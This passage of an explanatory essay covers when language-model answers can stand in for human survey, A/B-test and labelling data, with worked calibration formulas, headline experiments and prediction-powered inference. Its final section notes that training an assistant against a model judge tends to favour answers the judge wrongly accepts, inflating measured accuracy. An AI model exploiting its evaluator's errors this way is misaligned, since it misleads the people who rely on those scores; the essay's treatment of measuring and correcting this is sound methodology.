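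Simulate-then-validate is the safest of the three, but most effects in social science are small, and a slight bias in the model can hide or reverse a small effect. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations by Manning, Zhu and Horton that predicted the correct sign for 10 of 12 effects. The two wrong predictions were for effects among the smaller ones.

### Why past success gives no guarantee

Validate-then-simulate is the most tempting approach because it could provide answers where human data are scarce or impossible to get. Researchers have suggested using it to simulate people from the past, responses to questionnaires too long for anyone to finish, and experiments that would be unethical to run, but in these cases nobody can find out whether the model is wrong.

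The questions used for validation may have been in the model's training data, in which case its score on them overstates how well it will do on questions outside that data. Few researchers have checked for this. Of 53 studies in the review by Anthis and colleagues, only one tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with people's predictions of the same results.

As in the climate study, a model can also match individual answers fairly well and still get an effect wrong. It can even reverse the effect. Suppose 50% of customers who read message A would use a locker, compared with 60% of those who read message B, and a model predicts 90% of individual answers correctly in each group. If all its errors for A change a no to a yes, and all its errors for B change a yes to a no, it will predict 60% for A and 50% for B.

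Real errors rarely follow a neat pattern, but they can still bias a study's estimates. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami's team in which labels with 90% accuracy produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time. To rule out this problem, a researcher would have to know that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares, and a researcher who knew that would have little need for simulated responses.

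If a validation study draws its questions at random from a set defined in advance, as Manning and Horton did with their games, the measured accuracy holds for the whole set even if the model has memorised part of it. The model may still do badly on any particular question.

### Two conditions for replacing human answers

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify work out the conditions under which model answers would reveal an effect on people. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of something. The framework comes from medicine, where researchers often measure a quick substitute for the outcome they care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. This works if the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure.

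Let W be the version a person sees, X what the researcher knows about the case beforehand, Y the human answer and Y* the model's answer. The first condition, surrogacy, is

Y ⊥ W | X, Y*,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, the model's answer carries all of the version's influence on the human answer. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 5 for one message with an apology and for another without. Surrogacy requires that similar customers also rate the two messages equally on average. If they rate the apology higher, the model's answer has missed part of its influence.

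The other condition, comparability, concerns the cases in which only the model has answered. Let P be 0 for cases with human answers and 1 for cases without. Then

Y ⊥ P | X, Y*,

which means that the relation between model and human answers is the same in both. If a predicted 5 corresponded to an average human rating of 4.2 in past tests, it must correspond to 4.2 in the new one as well. The past tests must also cover the range of predictions that come up in the new one.

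If both conditions hold, the model doesn't need to be accurate. The researcher uses the past tests to learn a function μ(x, y*), the average human answer for each combination of background x and model answer y*. For a new test, the estimated effect is

average of μ(X, Y*) for version B − average of μ(X, Y*) for version A.

The function converts predictions that are too high or too spread out into realistic human answers. This requires much less of the model than answering exactly as people do.

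Past experiments can show that surrogacy fails, but they can't show that it will hold for a new kind of message. Comparability is even harder to check because it concerns cases without human answers. Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on people is correct because of its design, whereas a test on a model depends on assumptions that are hardest to justify for the most novel ideas.

### Headlines phrased as questions

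Persson and colleagues tried their method on headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, in which visitors randomly saw different headlines for the same article. In 417 of the tests, only one of the two headlines was phrased as a question. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the predictions. They then calibrated these averages with three statistical methods, always leaving out the tests whose results they were predicting.

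| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated, linear | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The model correctly predicted that questions in headlines put readers off, but it underestimated by how much. In survey experiments, models tend to overestimate effects, often by a factor of about two. Halving the model's predictions to correct for this would have recovered only about a fifth of the actual headline effect. The difference may arise partly because GPT-4o-mini was forecasting click rates rather than playing a reader, and models seem to exaggerate less when forecasting. A correction learned from one kind of experiment can therefore make predictions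 for another kind less accurate.

Persson and colleagues say that the two more flexible methods, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, closed the gap. They found that the remaining difference from the human effect was small enough to be due to chance. But both estimates were still about a third too small, so the data are just as compatible with a real shortfall.

Averaging several predictions matters because random variation between a model's answers weakens the calibrated effect. With a linear calibration, the share of the effect that survives is

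signal / (signal + noise / K),

where signal is the variation in the model's average predictions, noise is the variation between its repeated answers and K is the number of answers averaged. If signal and noise are equal, a single answer recovers half the effect and an average of ten recovers 91%.

Headlines are also an unusually favourable case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, calls them nearly ideal because the versions are short and similar, and models are trained on a lot of text about what makes people click. The effect of a new price or page layout would be much harder to predict. Few companies have thousands of past experiments of a single type to calibrate with.

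### Correcting a model with 400 human answers

Calibration is on firmer ground when the human answers come from the same pool of cases as the model's. Suppose the delivery firm has a large pool of paired messages, A and B, and wants to know how often customers would choose A. People label 400 randomly chosen pairs, with one customer judging each. A model labels the same 400 and another 10,000 from the pool. The corrected estimate is

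model's share for A in the 10,000 + average human-minus-model difference in the 400,

counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0.

People choose A in 58% of the 400 pairs. If the model chooses A in 71% of both the 400 and the 10,000 pairs, the average difference is 58 − 71 = −13 points and the corrected estimate is 71 − 13 = 58%, the same as the human result alone. A model can also help correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose another model chooses A in 62% of the 10,000 pairs but in 64% of the 400. The 400 probably include slightly too many pairs in which A is the better message, so the corrected estimate is 62 + (58 − 64) = 56%.

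Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on how often the model disagrees with people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to their software, give the variances for experiments. For a single share, the formula becomes

variance = Var(S)/10,000 + Var(Y − S)/400,

where S is the model's answer and Y the human one. For choices between two options, Var(S) is s(1 − s) if the model chooses A with frequency s, and Var(Y − S) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average difference.

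The 400 human answers alone have a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 / 400 = 0.00061. Now compare two models. A weak labeller chooses A in 71% of pairs and disagrees with people on 31%, which gives

0.71 × 0.29 / 10,000 + (0.31 − 0.13²) / 400 = 0.00002 + 0.00073 = 0.00075.

This is larger than 0.00061, so the firm would have done better to ignore the model. A strong labeller chooses A in 62% of pairs and disagrees with people on 12%, which gives

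0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + (0.12 − 0.04²) / 400 = 0.00002 + 0.00030 = 0.00032.

The result is now as precise as one based on about 1.9 times as many human answers. In both calculations, nearly all the variance comes from the 400 differences, so labelling a million more pairs with the model would hardly improve the precision.

The firm can limit the damage from a weak labeller by giving the model less weight:

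human share in the 400 + λ × (model's share in the 10,000 − model's share in the 400).

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. Variance is lowest at a λ of about 0.37 for the weak labeller and 0.74 for the strong one.

| Estimate | Variance | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human answers alone | 0.00061 | 2.5 | 400 |
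| Weak labeller, full correction | 0.00075 | 2.7 | 323 |
| Weak labeller, best weight | 0.00054 | 2.3 | 453 |
| Strong labeller, full correction | 0.00032 | 1.8 | 762 |
| Strong labeller, best weight | 0.00028 | 1.7 | 880 |

The firm would have to estimate the best weight from its own data, so the real gains would be slightly smaller.

### How much models add in practice

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, adapted it to experiments that combine people with simulated participants. They treat people's answers as the standard and the model's as extra observations that may or may not be informative. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also recommends using simulated responses to supplement people's answers.

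The most a model can add follows from the correlation ρ between its answers and people's. With the best weight and unlimited model answers, n human answers are worth

n / (1 − ρ²).

Doubling the value of the human answers takes a correlation of about 0.71 between the model's predictions and those answers. In the study of life stories, GPT-5.4's choices correlated with individual people's at 0.36 at most, which would make 400 human answers as informative as about 460. If the firm asks all its customers one question, such as whether they want lockers, the model helps only to the extent that it can predict how their answers differ. The digital twins in Peng's new studies had an average correlation of about 0.2 with their human counterparts, which is equivalent to having about 4% more human answers.

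Actual gains have been about this small. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% in two large social surveys. Van Loon and Kanopka's guide shows a larger gain, but in an example with invented data and correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.77. In that example, spending $5,000 on 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants gives the precision of about 1,900 people, and 97% of the money still goes on people.

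Zhu and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to simulate effects in three foreign-policy experiments, then calibrated them with a quarter of the human data. The average error was 0.100 with the full correction, 0.086 with the human answers alone and 0.085 with an estimated weight, which was typically only 0.11 to 0.12. Calibration greatly improved on the raw simulation, but using the human answers alone did too.

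Results for preference labels are similar. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human comparisons with 1,000 or 2,000 labelled by a model. The model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, so giving all its labels the same weight brought a marginal gain. A method that first identified the comparisons on which the model tends to agree with people did considerably better, which suggests that it may help to learn where a model is reliable.

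All these methods need suitable human samples. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately overrepresented some kinds of people, adding the simulation reduced the error in only 41% of 120,000 trials and increased it on average. Most calibration methods also assume that earlier human answers don't influence which comparisons people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A developer who sends people the pairs that look most contested so far needs a method designed to account for that influence.

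### A correct total with wrong labels

Calibration corrects an estimate about a population, but not individual labels or each person's predicted choice. The strong labeller disagrees with people on 12% of pairs, so about 1,200 of its 10,000 labels are wrong. In about 800 of these it chose A when the customer would have chosen B, and in about 400 the reverse. The corrected total of 58% doesn't identify the wrong labels, and a reward model trained on all 10,000 learns from the errors too.

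Changing labels to match the corrected total can increase the number of errors. The firm could change 400 randomly chosen A labels to B, which would lower the model's share of A labels from 62% to 58%. But because most of the A labels were right, about 348 correct labels would become wrong and only 52 wrong ones would become right. The number of errors would rise from 1,200 to about 1,500.

Some methods use human answers to predict the model's error from features of each case. If the 400 pairs show that the model overrates apologies, the firm can lower its scores for messages that apologise. This may improve the labels for training, but it corrects only errors that follow a pattern visible in the human sample. The firm can't learn from it that Dana, unlike most customers who resemble her, finds apologies irritating.

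The same limit applies to estimates for groups. A corrected total can be right even if the model overestimates support for lockers in the city and underestimates it in the countryside. To correct the countryside estimate, the firm needs enough answers from people who live there. If only 20 of its 400 respondents do, and they are evenly split, an estimate based on their answers alone has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

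### The evidence a new use needs

Anyone who plans to rely on model answers should first state the quantity they need, such as the total vote for lockers, Dana's own vote, or the share of customers who prefer one message to another. They should then test the model on that quantity rather than on the effect of adding an apology.

The people and questions in the test should also match those in the intended use. For a vote in one village, the firm should ask a random sample of that village's customers rather than whoever answers online surveys. For training labels, it should draw pairs at random from the outputs it plans to label rather than write pairs that differ in only one respect.

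The model's score then needs a baseline. For predictions about individuals, the baselines should include the item average, which was more accurate than the model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. For choices between two options, the equivalent is always predicting the majority's choice. For a population estimate, the relevant comparison is with an estimate from the same human answers without the model, because a calibrated estimate that beats only the raw simulation gives no reason to use the simulation.

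How many human answers to collect depends on what a mistake would cost. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a human pilot study to minimise

people in the pilot × cost per person + people affected × loss per person × chance of a serious error.

A firm choosing between two email subject lines might reasonably skip the pilot survey if its method has worked on similar ones. A council closing a bus route should ask many more people, because a wrong forecast could do a lot of harm. A pilot is also more useful when the question is new, because past data are then a poorer guide to the model's errors.

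A model judge needs repeated checks while an assistant is being trained, because training changes the answers being judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why an old correction can fail even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In its illustration, a judge accepts 90% of the answers that people consider correct and 30% of those they consider incorrect. If 40% of the assistant's answers are correct before training, the judge accepts 54%, which is 14 points too many. If 90% are correct after training, the judge accepts 84%, which is 6 points too few. Subtracting the old 14 points would then give 70% instead of 90%.

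Lee and colleagues avoid this by correcting for the two acceptance rates separately:

true share = (share accepted − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3).

When the judge accepts 84% of answers, the formula gives 90%, which is the true share of correct answers. But the formula assumes that the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers don't change, and training tends to favour whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose that after training only 60% of the answers are correct, and the judge now accepts half of the incorrect ones. It accepts 74% overall, so the formula gives 73% instead of 60%.

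Only new human judgments of the current outputs would reveal this error, preferably on random samples and from people who haven't seen the model's verdict. The same check is needed when the labelling model is replaced with a new version, since Spotify warns that a calibration learned today may no longer be valid in six months.
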